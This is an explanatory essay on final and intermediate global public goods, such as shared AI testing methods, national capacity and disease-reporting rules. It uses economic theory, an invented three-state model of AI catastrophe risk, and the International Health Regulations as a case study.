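# Intermediate and final global public goods in AI governance

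## What final and intermediate global public goods are

A global public good is a benefit that reaches all or nearly all countries. Nobody can exclude a country from it, and one country's use of it does not reduce what is available to others. Peace, a stable climate and the eradication of a disease are the usual examples. Economists and international organisations divide these goods into final and intermediate ones. A final global public good is an outcome that people want for its own sake, such as a world without polio. An intermediate global public good is an input that countries everywhere can use, such as an agreed set of health regulations, and is valued for the outcome it helps to produce.

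In AI governance, the final good is a lower risk of catastrophe from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The intermediate goods are inputs to that outcome, including shared technical standards, methods for testing AI systems, and records of incidents. Some of these inputs come from AI safety institutes, meaning government-backed bodies that test advanced AI systems and study their risks, whatever their official names. Even if governments agree entirely on the outcome, they still have to determine, for each input, whether they must supply it together or whether one national body can supply it alone.

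### Public, club and global goods

A public good is non-rival, meaning one person's use of it leaves no less for anyone else, and non-excludable, meaning nobody can shut others out. Inge Kaul, who edited the United Nations' main books on the subject, gave the example of a street sign in a passage reprinted in *Global Public Goods, transnational public goods* (Ress 2013). Looking at the sign does not wear it out, and hiding it from some passers-by would be difficult and expensive. Whoever puts up the sign cannot bill the people who read it, so each of them does best to wait for somebody else to pay. Economists call this free riding. It explains why markets supply too few public goods, and it is economists' standard reason for governments to step in.

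The owner of a club good can exclude outsiders, and each member's use takes little away from the others. The glossary in Stakeholder Forum's *Global Public Goods Paper* gives the example of a film screening, where the cinema turns away anyone without a ticket and everyone inside sees the same film.

Whether a public good is global depends on its spillover range, the area over which people benefit from it. A lighthouse benefits ships within sight of it. The eradication of smallpox benefits people everywhere, because children in every country now grow up without the risk of catching it, whether or not their country helped pay for the campaign. Smallpox is the only human disease to have been eradicated, according to the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Global Public Goods for Health* (2025).

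The best-known definition of a global public good comes from *Global Public Goods*, a collection of papers that Kaul, Grunberg and Stern edited at the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) in 1999. Under this definition, the benefits must cover more than one group of countries, reach several population groups and preferably all of them, and meet the needs of people now living without closing off the options of later generations.

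A global public good need not benefit everyone equally. *Defining International Public Goods* (Morrissey, te Velde and Hewitt, 2002) uses malaria as an example. Eradicating the disease would be worth far more to a Ugandan than to an Icelander, but both would get the same benefit, a risk of zero. If malaria merely becomes rarer, the Icelander, whose risk was already imperceptible, gains nothing, so the chapter classes a reduction in the disease as closer to a regional public good. How far a benefit reaches can therefore depend on how completely countries supply it.

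### Where the pair of terms comes from

The phrase "global public good" dates back at least to the early 1990s, but the 1999 UNDP book established it in development policy. Kaul and colleagues wanted a new rationale for international cooperation because governments were already spending aid money on problems that had little to do with poverty, such as the ozone hole and financial volatility. The book's chapter of definitions includes the terms "final" and "intermediate". In a review also titled *Global Public Goods*, Alford illustrates them with peace as the final good and an international regime that keeps the peace as the intermediate one, and notes that philosophers would traditionally have called these inherent and instrumental goods. Alford also counted three different typologies of global public goods in the book and concluded that the theory was still a work in progress.

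The glossary that Stakeholder Forum reproduces, and credits to the 1999 book, gives the fullest definitions. Final public goods are those "desired for consumption", such as clean air, efficient markets or peace. The inputs needed to produce them can be private or public. Intermediate public goods are public goods that "enter the production path" of a final one. For clean air or a stable climate, the glossary's examples are the Kyoto Protocol (the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gas emissions) and national regimes for energy and forest management. Private inputs are therefore excluded. A dose of vaccine, for example, helps to control a disease, but it is a private good because two people cannot use the same dose.

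The World Health Organization (WHO) later gave a simpler definition, which Ress quotes. It describes final public goods as "outcomes", such as the eradication of polio, and intermediate public goods as contributing to their provision. The WHO's example of an intermediate good is the International Health Regulations, the rules by which states try to stop communicable diseases from crossing borders. Defining final goods by outcomes rather than consumption has a practical advantage, since it is much easier to find out whether polio is gone than whether the world has obtained "efficient markets".

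*What is a global public good?*, published in the magazine The Broker in July 2010, gives a third version of the distinction. Its typology has several boxes, one of which sorts goods by production stage. That box lists financial stability, peace and the control of communicable diseases as final goods. Pharmaceutical knowledge is intermediate because it contributes to disease control, and an international agreement on banking regulation is intermediate because it contributes to financial stability.

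The banking case shows how such a chain works. A bank that makes risky loans can earn large profits, and if the loans fail it loses at most the capital it put in. But its collapse may cause other institutions to fail, so the cost to everyone else can be many times the bank's own loss. Kaul, Grunberg and Stern (1999), in *Globale öffentliche Güter*, an expanded German version of their introduction, describe this gap between private and public cost as an external effect. Rules that limit risky lending narrow the gap. In a connected financial system, one country's rules protect it only partly, so governments have a reason to agree on common rules. Savers and firms want the resulting stability, and the agreement helps them only to the extent that banks and supervisors act on it.

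Todd Sandler is an economist who has written on international public goods since the 1990s. In the passages from his work that Ress collects, he separates pure from impure public goods and global from regional ones, but does not distinguish final from intermediate ones. By Alford's account, Sandler's own chapter in the 1999 book added generations to the classification and arrived at sixteen types. Sandler is known for his analysis of aggregation technologies, the rules by which countries' separate contributions combine into a total. Kaul (2016), in *Putting Climate Finance into Context*, traces that concept to a 1983 article by Jack Hirshleifer and credits Sandler, partly with Richard Cornes, with refining and applying it.

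Interest in global public goods faded somewhat after 2001 and came back with COVID-19. Worley (2020) reported in *The return of 'global public goods'* that world leaders at a European Commission pledging summit repeatedly used the phrase to insist on equitable access to any vaccine their money helped develop. That use is looser than the glossary's, because doses run out even though the knowledge of how to make a vaccine can serve every country at once.

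### The same good in two chains

Whether a good is final or intermediate depends on the chain in which one places it. The glossary's example is knowledge. People want some knowledge for its own sake, but medical knowledge is used to make vaccines, which contribute to the final good labelled "malaria controlled" in the glossary.

Even the standard final goods can move. Financial stability and peace are both final in *What is a global public good?*. Yet James Gustave Speth, then head of UNDP, wrote in his foreword to the book by Kaul and colleagues that nobody can end poverty without peace, financial stability and a secure environment. In that sentence all three are inputs. (The end of poverty is not itself a public good on the strict definition, as Morrissey and colleagues point out, because one household's higher income does nothing for its neighbour who remains poor.)

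Calling something an intermediate good is incomplete without naming the final good it serves, though this does not make the labels arbitrary. A catalogue of the ways AI systems fail might interest computer scientists for its own sake, but a government that pays for one to reduce the risk of catastrophe is treating it as an input and would judge it by whether it reduces that risk.

### Core and complementary activities

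Morrissey, te Velde and Hewitt instead distinguish core from complementary activities, a division they take mostly from the World Bank's 2001 *Global Development Finance* report. A core activity produces an international public good, and may be a worldwide programme or an activity in one country whose benefits spill over to others. In the Bank's version, complementary activities prepare countries to consume what core activities provide, and usually create a national public good as well. Morrissey and colleagues also count as complementary some national work that a country needs before it can contribute to producing international public goods.

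Their example is a student from a poor country who is educated in a rich one. If she then works for a global research institution, her education has helped to produce worldwide knowledge. If she returns home and helps her country use research done elsewhere, her education has helped the country to consume that knowledge. The education is not an international public good in either case.

Malaria illustrates the difference between the two divisions. The glossary itself classifies the disease, the medical knowledge and the vaccines. The middle-column entries for mosquito control and clinics follow from the glossary's definition.

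| Item | Final or intermediate | Core or complementary |
|---|---|---|
| Malaria eliminated worldwide | Final | Core |
| Published research on malaria | Intermediate | Core as knowledge, complementary as a step towards health |
| Vaccine doses | An input, but a private good | Complementary (production) |
| Mosquito control in one country | An input, but a national good | Complementary (production) |
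| Local health clinics | A national input where they help to stop transmission, otherwise outside the division | Complementary (mainly consumption) |

The two divisions match in the top row but differ almost everywhere else. Under the final/intermediate division, published research and mosquito control both contribute to a world without malaria. But only the research is an intermediate *global* public good, meaning an input that is useful worldwide. Any country can use the research, whereas spraying in one country does not clear mosquitoes from another. Morrissey and colleagues have a term for the spraying and for the clinics. The final/intermediate division handles the clinics badly because it has no category for work that helps people benefit from an existing good.

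Their scheme is also inconsistent in places. They classify research on a disease as complementary when discussing health, but count research as core in their conclusion, where the example is global warming. They say at one point that national goods that contribute to an international one "can both be considered core", but elsewhere classify such goods as complementary. They admit that many of their classifications are imprecise. Peacekeeping, for instance, is core to regional security but complementary to global security, which is the same problem as with the two chains.

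Still, terms from both schemes are useful for working out who has to supply what. "Intermediate global public good" refers to the shared input, and "complementary activity" refers to the national work that lets a country contribute or benefit. The distinction also matters for budgeting, because a plan that funds only the shared inputs would miss the cost of implementation. Morrissey and colleagues split the cost of providing an international public good into research, coordination and implementation, and find that implementation is the part most relevant to low-income countries, which are the least able to pay for it.

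### The objection that the term persuades more than it explains

Not everyone thinks these categories are worth refining. Long and Woolley (2009) argue in *Global Public Goods: Critique of a UN Discourse* that the whole concept works better as rhetoric than as analysis.

Long and Woolley object partly because the concept of a public good mixes two separate properties. Private goods are generally both rival and excludable, but few goods are both non-rival and non-excludable. Fish in the open sea are non-excludable because nobody can keep the boats away, but every catch leaves less for the next boat, so they are overused. Knowledge about a patented seed is non-rival because any number of farmers could apply it at once, but the patent holder can shut them out, so it is underused. The first problem calls for limits on access and the second for wider access. Kaul and her co-editors accept that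 pure cases are rare and use "public good" for anything with either property, which Long and Woolley think invites confusion. Long and Woolley prefer older, more specific tools: the theory of externalities for effects on others that prices do not capture, and the theories of clubs and natural monopoly for goods that are non-rival but excludable.

Long and Woolley use avian flu as an example. The virus spreads regardless of who has paid to stop it, so protection from contagion looks like a public good. But treating and preventing the illness takes medical knowledge and medicines. Their owners can withhold both, and medicines can also run out. In Long and Woolley's view, these are separate problems with separate remedies, and the heading "global public good of health" blurs them.

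Long and Woolley also object that the more abstractly a good is described, the more public it appears. One person's health does not reduce anyone else's, but health care is limited because a surgeon cannot operate on two patients at once. They accuse Kaul and her co-editors of exploiting this difference. The final goods, such as peace and financial stability, are abstract conditions and public almost by definition. The intermediate goods are concrete, and turn out to be club goods or local public goods "at best". Trade regimes have members. A peacekeeping mission goes to one place and not another, and the states that contribute troops and the permanent members of the Security Council have their own interests in where it goes. Long and Woolley call it a "sleight of hand" to label such things global public goods because they serve a global purpose.

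They also argue that the term succeeded because it makes the miscellaneous tasks of UN agencies seem unified and suggests that the agencies should coordinate them. Yet the theory can at most identify a collective action problem. It can't show that governments, which have their own interests and blind spots, will succeed where markets fail.

Kaul had answered the charge of mixed properties before it was made. Kaul and Mendoza (2003), in *Advancing the Concept of Public Goods*, separated the basic properties of a good from the characteristics that society has assigned to it, and reserved the name "public good" for goods that are non-exclusive in fact. Kaul's 2016 definition kept two levels, a good's potential to be available to all and its actual availability. On this view, publicness is mostly a social or political choice. The patented seed fits this view because the knowledge could be public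 but patent law prevents it. The 2010 typology in The Broker also covers such cases. It classifies multilateral trade agreements and the QWERTY keyboard as non-rival goods that somebody has kept or made open to all, and patented knowledge as a good with restricted access.

Kaul's distinction between what everyone could use and what everyone can use now works well for knowledge but less well for fish, which remain rival whatever the access rules. It also doesn't answer the objection that an intermediate good, such as a banking agreement, isn't public just because the final good, financial stability, is. But Long and Woolley overstate this objection when they treat intermediate goods as a class. The text of the International Health Regulations is as concrete as a peacekeeping mission, and every health ministry in the world can use it at the same time. It is more sensible to judge each intermediate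 good on its own properties, asking both whether everyone could use it and whether everyone can use it now. A method for testing AI systems could serve every government at no extra cost. If one AI safety institute and a few companies keep it to themselves, it is a club good by choice.

Kaul partly accepts the complaint that the theory finds problems without solving them. She writes that states, like markets, can fail to provide global public goods, though a state that refuses a deal may be objecting to poor terms rather than trying to free-ride. She proposes sketching a provision path for each good, showing which public and private inputs it needs, which of them are national and which international, in what order they have to arrive, and who is best placed to supply each. In 2016 she observed that nobody had yet done this for most global public goods.

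## How to tell which level must supply a good

A provision path of the kind Kaul proposes has to specify who supplies each input. Buchholz and Sandler's survey of the economic literature, *Global Public Goods* (2021), lists four properties that affect how well countries supply a good and what institutional help they need: non-rivalry, non-excludability, spillover range and aggregation technology. The last two matter most for choosing a level. The spillover range shows which countries have a stake in the good, and the aggregation technology shows how many of them have to act.

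The number of countries that benefit from a good can be very different from the number needed to supply it. Sandler's *Global Public Goods* (2023), a set of slides for the United Nations, includes the example of a comet heading for the Earth. Every country would have a stake in diverting it, but one country with the right rocket could do so.

### How contributions combine

In the table, g₁ to gₙ are the contributions of n countries, and G is the amount of the good that results. The table gives the formula for each aggregation rule and the value of G when three imaginary countries contribute 2, 4 and 9 units. A "game" is a situation in which each country's best choice depends on the others' choices. The games and remedies draw on Sandler's slides and on a chapter each by Sandler and the economist Scott Barrett in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006).

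| Rule | Formula | G for 2, 4 and 9 | Game it tends to create | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | G = g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ | 15 | Prisoners' dilemma: all gain if all contribute, but each does best if only the others do | An enforceable agreement; grants and loans |
| Weighted sum | G = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ | 19, with weights 3, 1 and 1 | A milder prisoners' dilemma | Monitoring, to find out whose contribution counts most |
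| Weakest link | G = min(g₁, …, gₙ) | 2 | Coordination: each country wants to match the others | Building capacity where a country cannot keep up |
| Threshold | G = g₁ + … + gₙ if that sum is at least T, otherwise 0 | 15 if T = 12; 0 if T = 20 | Coordination: contributing pays only if enough others do it | Pooling contributions |
| Best shot | G = max(g₁, …, gₙ) | 9 | Capable countries may wait for each other, or duplicate each other's work | One capable country, or a pool where no country is capable |

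Under summation, a unit counts the same whichever country supplies it, which makes free riding easy. Suppose a unit costs its supplier 10 and is worth 6 to each of three countries. Together they gain 18, but the supplier gains only 6, so each country would rather leave the spending to the others. In practice, countries usually supply something. Barrett points out that the first cuts in pollution cost almost nothing, so even a selfish government has reason to make them. Beyond that point, when one country cuts more, others tend to cut less, and some polluting industry may move to countries that have not acted. Governments therefore need an agreement they can enforce, such as the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

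Enforcement gets harder as the group grows. Barrett's example of an easy case is the Great Lakes, where the United States and Canada can each threaten to resume polluting if the other does, and each would have good reason to carry out the threat. If a hundred countries resumed polluting to punish one defector, they would mostly hurt themselves, so the defector has little reason to believe the threat. When the United States declined to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, the other parties went ahead with it.

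In the standard model, a transfer from one contributing country to another leaves the total supply of the good, G, unchanged, because the country that gains income gives more and the country that loses it gives less by the same amount. Sandler's slides mention two exceptions. G rises if the money comes from a country that was contributing nothing, or if it goes to a country that can produce more of the good with it.

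Acid rain is closer to a weighted sum, since the damage from a tonne of emissions depends on where they are emitted and where they land. Sandler expects less undersupply in this case because a country whose own contribution counts heavily cannot easily rely on others to act. He recommends monitoring because governments have to know the weights before they can act on them.

The usual illustration of the weakest-link rule is Hirshleifer's island, which *Public good agreements under the weakest‐link technology* takes from his 1983 article. The islanders build dykes against the sea, and the lowest dyke determines how well the island is protected. Nobody gains by building higher than the lowest dyke or by relying on the neighbours' dykes, so there is no incentive to free ride. Sandler's 2006 chapter accordingly calls the outlook promising where countries have similar incomes and tastes. If one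 country cannot afford its stretch of dyke, the others have a reason to pay for it, but each would prefer somebody else to do so, and the free-rider problem returns.

Even if every country can afford its share, matching may not be enough. Barrett considers a disease that every country except one has eliminated. If the last country would gain by eliminating it too, countries need only be confident that the others will do the same. If it wouldn't gain, eradication is a prisoners' dilemma, and the others must pay that country or put pressure on it.

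Strict weakest-link problems, where the smallest contribution alone sets the outcome, are rarer than the literature suggests. Resistance to antibiotics fits a weaker-link rule better, because the smallest contribution counts most but the others still count. Barrett classes it as a weakest-link problem because resistant strains from one careless country can spread to all the others, but he also says that countries can defend themselves with better public health and that a failure elsewhere makes them "more vulnerable".

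The formula G = ((g₁ʳ + … + gₙʳ)/n)^(1/r) covers these milder cases. At r = 1, G is the ordinary average. As r falls, G moves towards the minimum (weaker-link), and as r rises, it moves towards the maximum (better-shot). For contributions of 2, 4 and 9, G is 5 when r = 1. With r = −1, G is about 3.5, and an extra unit from the smallest contributor raises it by 0.84, while an extra unit from the largest raises it by only 0.05. With r = 2, G is about 5.8, and an extra unit from the largest contributor raises it the most.

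The supply of best-shot and threshold goods depends largely on whether one country gains enough to justify paying the whole cost. Call the cost K, and let B₁ be the benefit to the country that gains most. If B₁ is greater than K, Barrett expects the good to be supplied without a treaty, as polio vaccines were. If B₁ is less than K but the countries' combined benefits exceed K, no country will act alone, though all would be better off with the good. Barrett thinks countries will probably supply it in this case too, provided they coordinate their contributions. He may be too hopeful, since each country can still hold out for a smaller share of the cost.

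According to Sandler's slides, income inequality helps the supply of best-shot goods, because a very rich country is more likely to be able to supply one alone, but harms the supply of weakest-link goods, because a very poor country is more likely to fall short. The same distribution of wealth and expertise can therefore favour one input to a final good and hold back another.

It makes sense to apply the rules to each input separately, because governments can sometimes reach the same final good through a different intermediate good that is easier to cooperate on. A stable climate depends on the sum of emissions, which is about the least promising arrangement. But Barrett argues that a climate agreement could aim at new technologies instead. Inventing a technology is a single task, and once enough countries have adopted it, the rest may find it in their own interest to follow without enforcement.

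### Matching those who benefit with those who pay

The theory of spillover ranges comes from the study of federal states, where economists have long asked which tasks belong to a town, a province or the national government. The standard answer is fiscal equivalence, a principle named in Olson's *The Principle of "Fiscal Equivalence"* (1969). Feld's *Fiscal Federalism and Political Decision Structures* says that the people who benefit from a public service, pay for it and decide on it should be the same group. Its territorial version of the principle is that the area that benefits should match the borders of the government that runs and finances the programme.

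If a good's benefits extend beyond a government's border, the government has little reason to count what outsiders gain, so it supplies too little. If the benefits cover only part of its territory, some taxpayers pay for a service they don't receive, and people with no stake in it vote on how much to supply.

As a rule of thumb, subsidiarity assigns a task to the lowest level that covers the spillover range. Countries that share a land border have good reason to drive on the same side, and Barrett notes that Gibraltar switched sides in 1929, and Sweden in 1967, to reduce accidents. Road networks end at the coast, so an island can choose either side, and no world body needs to choose one for everyone. But pilots fly between continents and have to talk to controllers wherever they land, so a rule about their language must apply worldwide.

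Sandler warns in his 2006 chapter that governments "must not" follow subsidiarity "blindly". One of his exceptions is economies of scale, where the cost per unit falls as output grows. Suppose a testing laboratory costs $50 million to set up. Ten countries that each built one would spend $500 million before running any tests, so they might do better to share one, even if each country's tests benefited only itself. Sandler makes a similar exception for economies of scope, where one body can do several related tasks more cheaply than separate bodies could. A third exception is for best-shot and threshold goods that no country in the region can afford. For example, a disease may affect only a group of poor countries, so that the group covers its spillover range exactly, but those countries may lack the money to develop a vaccine.

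A federal state has a central government that can tax everyone who benefits from a good, but the world has no such government. The United Nations cannot levy taxes, and states join treaties voluntarily. So when fiscal equivalence assigns a good to the global level, it identifies who ought to share the cost and the decision, but no central authority can make them do so.

The aggregation rule is a better guide than the spillover range to who must produce a good. Even when the spillovers are worldwide, one national laboratory may be enough to produce a best-shot good. A worldwide body may be unable to produce a weakest-link good at all, because the missing contribution has to come from inside a particular country. A worldwide spillover range is still a reason for joint decisions and perhaps joint payment.

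### Private gains that lead a state to contribute

The examples so far have counted only the contributing state's share of the public benefit. Many activities also give that state a private benefit, and economists call the two kinds of benefit joint products. In the earlier summation example, a unit cost its supplier 10 and was worth 6 to each of three countries, so nobody supplied it. If supplying it also gives the supplier a private gain of 5, such as skilled jobs or better information, the supplier receives 11 at a cost of 10 and goes ahead. The other two countries still get 6 each.

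Basic education is an example within countries. A child who learns to read benefits privately, and her neighbours also gain from living among people who can read. Kaul, Conceição and colleagues, in *How to Improve the Provision of Global Public Goods*, give these wider benefits as one reason governments make schooling free and often compulsory. Sandler's examples between countries are NATO and UN peacekeeping, and he recommends designing institutions to increase the benefits specific to each contributor.

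Peacekeeping also shows the drawbacks of doing so. The members of the Security Council, above all the permanent ones, decide which missions to support and pay most of the cost. Barrett thinks this arrangement helps to supply peacekeeping, since those who pay get to choose. But as other states pay more of the cost, they press for a say in the decisions or for seats on the Council. And a state attracted by private gains will favour the work that produces them, which may not be the work that the public good most needs.

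Private gains can also discourage supply. A country may earn more by keeping a useful discovery secret than by publishing it. Predicting whether a state will supply a good alone therefore requires counting its private gains from both supplying and withholding the good, because a prediction based only on the public benefit may be wrong.

### Three meanings of "supplied internationally"

People who say that a good needs international supply can mean at least three things, and these require different institutions.

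They may mean that a common body should make the good. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets standards for air travel. Under the rules Barrett describes, pilots on international flights must be proficient in English or in the local language of the countries they fly to, and air traffic controllers must be proficient in both, so any pilot and controller share at least one language. One state could have written this rule, but the others would have had to accept it, and a body in which they all take part can more easily get them to do so.

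They may instead mean that several countries should share the cost. The campaign against smallpox worked partly in this way. National health services did much of the work inside their own borders, and the poor countries where the disease remained met about two-thirds of their own costs. Outside assistance came to about $100 million. World Health Organization members had voted to make about a third of it compulsory, according to a fixed scale, and the rest depended on bilateral aid and voluntary gifts, which Barrett calls "miserly". Other projects, such as the European physics laboratory CERN and the ITER fusion reactor, combine joint payment with a common producer. Barrett thinks that building either one would probably not have been worth the cost to any single country.

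The third possibility is that one state makes the good and everyone uses it. The March of Dimes, a private American organisation, paid for the research behind the Salk and Sabin polio vaccines, which health workers now use all over the world. No international body had to commission them. Barrett also cites an estimate by Coe, Helpman and Hoffmaister (1997) that research in industrial countries may have raised output in developing countries by about $22 billion, equal to almost half of the official development aid given that year.

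However, a good that one state makes for itself will suit that state's needs. The United States developed polio vaccines because Americans caught polio. Diseases that afflict only poor countries have attracted much less research. Barrett quotes a figure that in 2000, 10% of global research funds went to the 90% of the disease burden that falls on the world's poorest people. Supply by one state therefore works when all other states share its problem and it lets them use what it has made.

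Who makes a good and who pays for it are separate questions, because the country best placed to make it may be unable to pay for it. Kaul and colleagues report an argument by the economist Agnar Sandmo about a public good that a poor country can produce more cheaply than a rich one. Producing it in the poor country saves the world money, but the resources come out of that country's other spending, so without a transfer from abroad it could end up worse off. Countries can then jointly fund work done at the national level, which is a common pattern for complementary activities.

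### An invented example with three states

The following example is invented, and its numbers describe no real country. Each of three states, A, B and C, hosts developers of powerful AI systems. With no testing at all, each state has a 10% chance over some period of being the source of a catastrophe that harms all three. Testing reduces this hazard to

hazard = 0.10 × (1 − e × c)

where e is the quality of the test method and c is national capacity, meaning how well the state can apply the method and act on the results. Both run from 0 to 1. The method is an intermediate global public good if its owner publishes it. Capacity is a complementary activity, and each state has its own.

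World risk is the chance that at least one catastrophe happens, which is one minus the product of the chances that A, B and C each avoid one. At the start, e is 0.5, and c is 0.8 in A and B and 0.2 in C. The hazard is 0.10 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.8), or 6%, in A and B, and 0.10 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.2), or 9%, in C. World risk is therefore 1 − (0.94 × 0.94 × 0.91), or 19.6%.

| Case | Hazard in A | Hazard in B | Hazard in C | World risk |
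|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start: shared e = 0.5, C's capacity 0.2 | 6.0% | 6.0% | 9.0% | 19.6% |
| Shared method improves to e = 0.9 | 2.8% | 2.8% | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| C's capacity rises to 0.8 instead | 6.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% | 16.9% |
| Both improvements | 2.8% | 2.8% | 2.8% | 8.2% |
| A keeps an e = 0.9 method secret, B and C have none | 2.8% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 21.3% |
| Start, but C hosts no hazard | 6.0% | 6.0% | 0% | 11.6% |

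The better method reduces world risk more than the extra capacity does because it lowers the hazard in all three states. In C, however, the hazard falls only from 9% to 8.2%, because few people there can use the method. If all three states had perfect capacity but still used the old method, world risk would be 14.3%, which is higher than with the better method and no new capacity.

The two improvements also reduce risk more together than they do separately. Alone, they lower world risk by 6.3 and 2.7 percentage points, a total of 9.0, but together they lower it by 11.4. This is because the formula multiplies e by c, so raising one has a larger effect when the other is high. Raising C's capacity from 0.2 to 0.8 cuts the hazard there by 3 points under the old method and by 5.4 points under the new one. Funders who treat shared methods and national capacity as rival projects, and fund whichever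 scores better alone, would miss this added benefit.

The aggregation rules apply separately to the two inputs, method and capacity. The method follows the best-shot rule if everyone can use the best one published, so one state could supply it. Capacity resembles a sum, because reducing the hazard by one percentage point lowers world risk by about 0.88 points in C and about 0.86 points in A. The reduction in C matters slightly more, as in a weaker-link good, but the difference is much smaller than on Hirshleifer's island, where only the lowest dyke matters.

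When A keeps the better method to itself and the others have none, world risk is 21.3%, higher than if all three shared the mediocre method. That result depends on B and C having no method. If they kept the mediocre method while only A used the better one, world risk would be 16.9%. Publishing the better method would still lower it to 13.3%, and A would benefit because a catastrophe anywhere harms A. But A might refuse to publish if secrecy gave it a large enough private gain, such as a lead over its rivals.

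If C hosts no developers, world risk in this model stays at 11.6% however much C spends on testing. A shared final good therefore doesn't by itself mean that every state must contribute every input, because that also depends on where the hazard is.

The model leaves out costs, so the table can't show which improvement a government should buy first. A better test method might cost far more or far less than training C's regulators. The model also treats e and c as independent, though a country with able testers might help improve the method. Finally, it assumes that the three states don't react to each other, but B might cut its spending once it sees C doing more.

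The most serious omission is dependence between hazards. Multiplying the chances of safety assumes that a failure in one state makes a failure in another neither more nor less likely. That would be wrong if developers in all three states used the same flawed software, or if the shared test method had a blind spot. Take the extreme case, in which the hazards overlap completely, so that a failure in any state always comes with a failure in every state whose hazard is at least as high. World risk is then simply the highest of the three hazards. It starts at 9%, falls to 8.2% with the better method, and falls to 6% with more capacity in C. The order of the two improvements has reversed, and safety has become a weakest-link good. (With both improvements, world risk is 2.8%.)

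Hazards can also move. If A and B test strictly and C does not, some developers may relocate to C, much as polluting industry may move to countries that have not cut emissions. Capacity in C would therefore have some value even if C has no hazard today. How much depends on how easily developers can move and how long C would need to build capacity once they arrived.

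## Disease control as a test of the distinction

Governments have cooperated against infectious disease for longer than against most other shared dangers, meeting in Paris to discuss cholera as early as 1851. Their record includes one complete success, the eradication of smallpox, and several outbreaks in which the disease spread even though the shared inputs existed.

### From a clinic to a controlled disease

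Suppose a nurse in a district clinic notices several patients with the same unusual pneumonia. She tells the health ministry, which sends samples to a national laboratory for testing. If the results are worrying, the government informs the WHO, which checks the report and alerts other countries. Health workers there look out for cases, isolate patients and trace their contacts. If enough countries do this well, the disease dies down.

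| Link in the chain | Kind of good | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinics and laboratories that detect cases | National (complementary activity) | Each state, sometimes with foreign money |
| A government's report of an outbreak | Intermediate global public good | The state where the outbreak is |
| Common rules on reporting | Intermediate global public good | States together, through the WHO |
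| Verification and worldwide alerts | Intermediate global public good | The WHO and its partners |
| Isolation and vaccination campaigns | National (complementary activity) | Each affected state |
| A controlled or eradicated disease | Final global public good | All the states where the disease could persist |

The government's report is an awkward case because every country can use it, but only one government can make it, and reporting may harm that government.

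Not everyone would class the laboratories as national public goods. The preface to the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Infectious Disease* (2006) says local capacity has "properties of global public goods" because international surveillance depends on it. Club de Madrid's *Global Public Health as a Global Public Good* (2026), a policy paper, drops the strict definition. It counts as a global public good anything that brings shared benefits across borders, creates collective risk when it is in short supply, and needs more cooperation than a single state can or will provide. Laboratories and some primary care qualify under this definition.

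The wider definition helps to justify foreign funding, but it makes it less clear who has to act. Other countries use a laboratory's results, but its staff and equipment remain a national resource. Club de Madrid's own division of labour reflects this difference, assigning standards and the sharing of pathogen information to the global level and delivery to the national and local levels.

National bodies also produce some intermediate goods. *Global public goods for health* (Moon, Røttingen and Frenk, 2017) gives the example of drug approvals. When the US Food and Drug Administration approves a new medicine, health ministries everywhere learn that its experts consider the drug safe and effective. The agency could make its decision more useful by publishing its reasons, and the WHO could help other countries adapt the decision to their own risks.

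The alert system also combines national and international work. The Pan American Health Organization (PAHO) describes four steps in verifying outbreaks: collecting reports and rumours, checking them quickly, distributing the information, and joining missions to the site where necessary. Canada's health ministry built software for the first step, which searches the world's news for signs of outbreaks. Davies (2009) dates the resulting network, GPHIN, to 1997, two years after the WHO began arguing for round-the-clock surveillance. A second network, for outbreak alert and response, followed in 2000.

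In *Global epidemiological surveillance*, a chapter of the UNDP book, Zacher (1999) sees international bodies mainly as catalysts that supply information and norms. States do most of the detection and control in this account, and weaker states need help building the capacity for it. This still describes the WHO well, since it can't run clinics in every country. News-scanning software has made it less dependent on governments for the first warning, but people in the affected country still have to confirm the outbreak and contain it.

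### What the International Health Regulations require

Until 2005, the International Health Regulations obliged states to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. The revised version covers any event that may become an international emergency. It also lets the WHO share information about an outbreak before the affected state confirms it. Previously the WHO needed that state's consent.

The revised Regulations also list the core capacities every state must have to detect, assess, report and respond to unusual health events, from the local clinic up to the ministry, and at designated ports, airports and land crossings. A state has 48 hours to assess an urgent event and another 24 to notify the WHO if notification is required.

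Unlike the text of the Regulations, these capacities must be funded in each country. States had until 2012 to build them, but only about one in five reported having done so by then. *Control of Communicable Diseases as a Global Public Good* (Hein, 2020) likewise attributes the Regulations' shortcomings to the many states that cannot meet these requirements.

Governments grade their own capacities every year. Since 2016 they can also invite outside experts to carry out a Joint External Evaluation, which scores each indicator from 1 to 5. Around 2020 the self-reported scores averaged about 65 out of 100. The Global Health Security Index, which independent researchers compile from public information, gave the average country 38.9 out of 100 in 2021. The Index covers more than the core capacities, so the difference does not measure how much governments exaggerate.

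A high score from outside assessors does not guarantee a good response either. In 2019 the Index ranked the United States and the United Kingdom first and second of 195 countries, and both went on to have more COVID-19 deaths per head than most other rich countries. Assessors can count laboratories and read emergency plans, but judging whether political leaders will act on a warning is much harder.

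### Why a government may hide an outbreak

When Peru reported cholera in 1991, its neighbours immediately banned its food. *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks* (Laxminarayan and Malani, 2006) puts the loss in food sales and tourism at $790 million, far more than the epidemic cost Peru in health and lost work. The paper uses game theory to model how the prospect of such losses affects a government's choices.

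In the model, a government first decides how much to spend on surveillance, which raises its chance of detecting an outbreak. If it detects one, it decides whether to tell the WHO. Reporting brings medical help but also immediate trade losses. Silence avoids those losses for now, but makes it more likely that the outbreak will grow into a national epidemic, which nobody can hide. The government reports if

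S ≤ [p(m) − p(m + c)] × E

where S is the trade loss from reporting, m is the country's own medical resources, c is the WHO's help, and p is the chance that the outbreak becomes an epidemic. E is what an epidemic would cost the government. It includes the trade losses that an epidemic would bring, and also the deaths, but only as far as the government cares about them.

In a hypothetical example, an epidemic would cost the government 1,000, and outside help would cut its probability from 50% to 20%, so the help is worth 300. The government will report an outbreak if reporting would lose it 200 in trade, and hide the outbreak if the loss would be 400. A country with good hospitals has less reason to report, because foreign help adds little.

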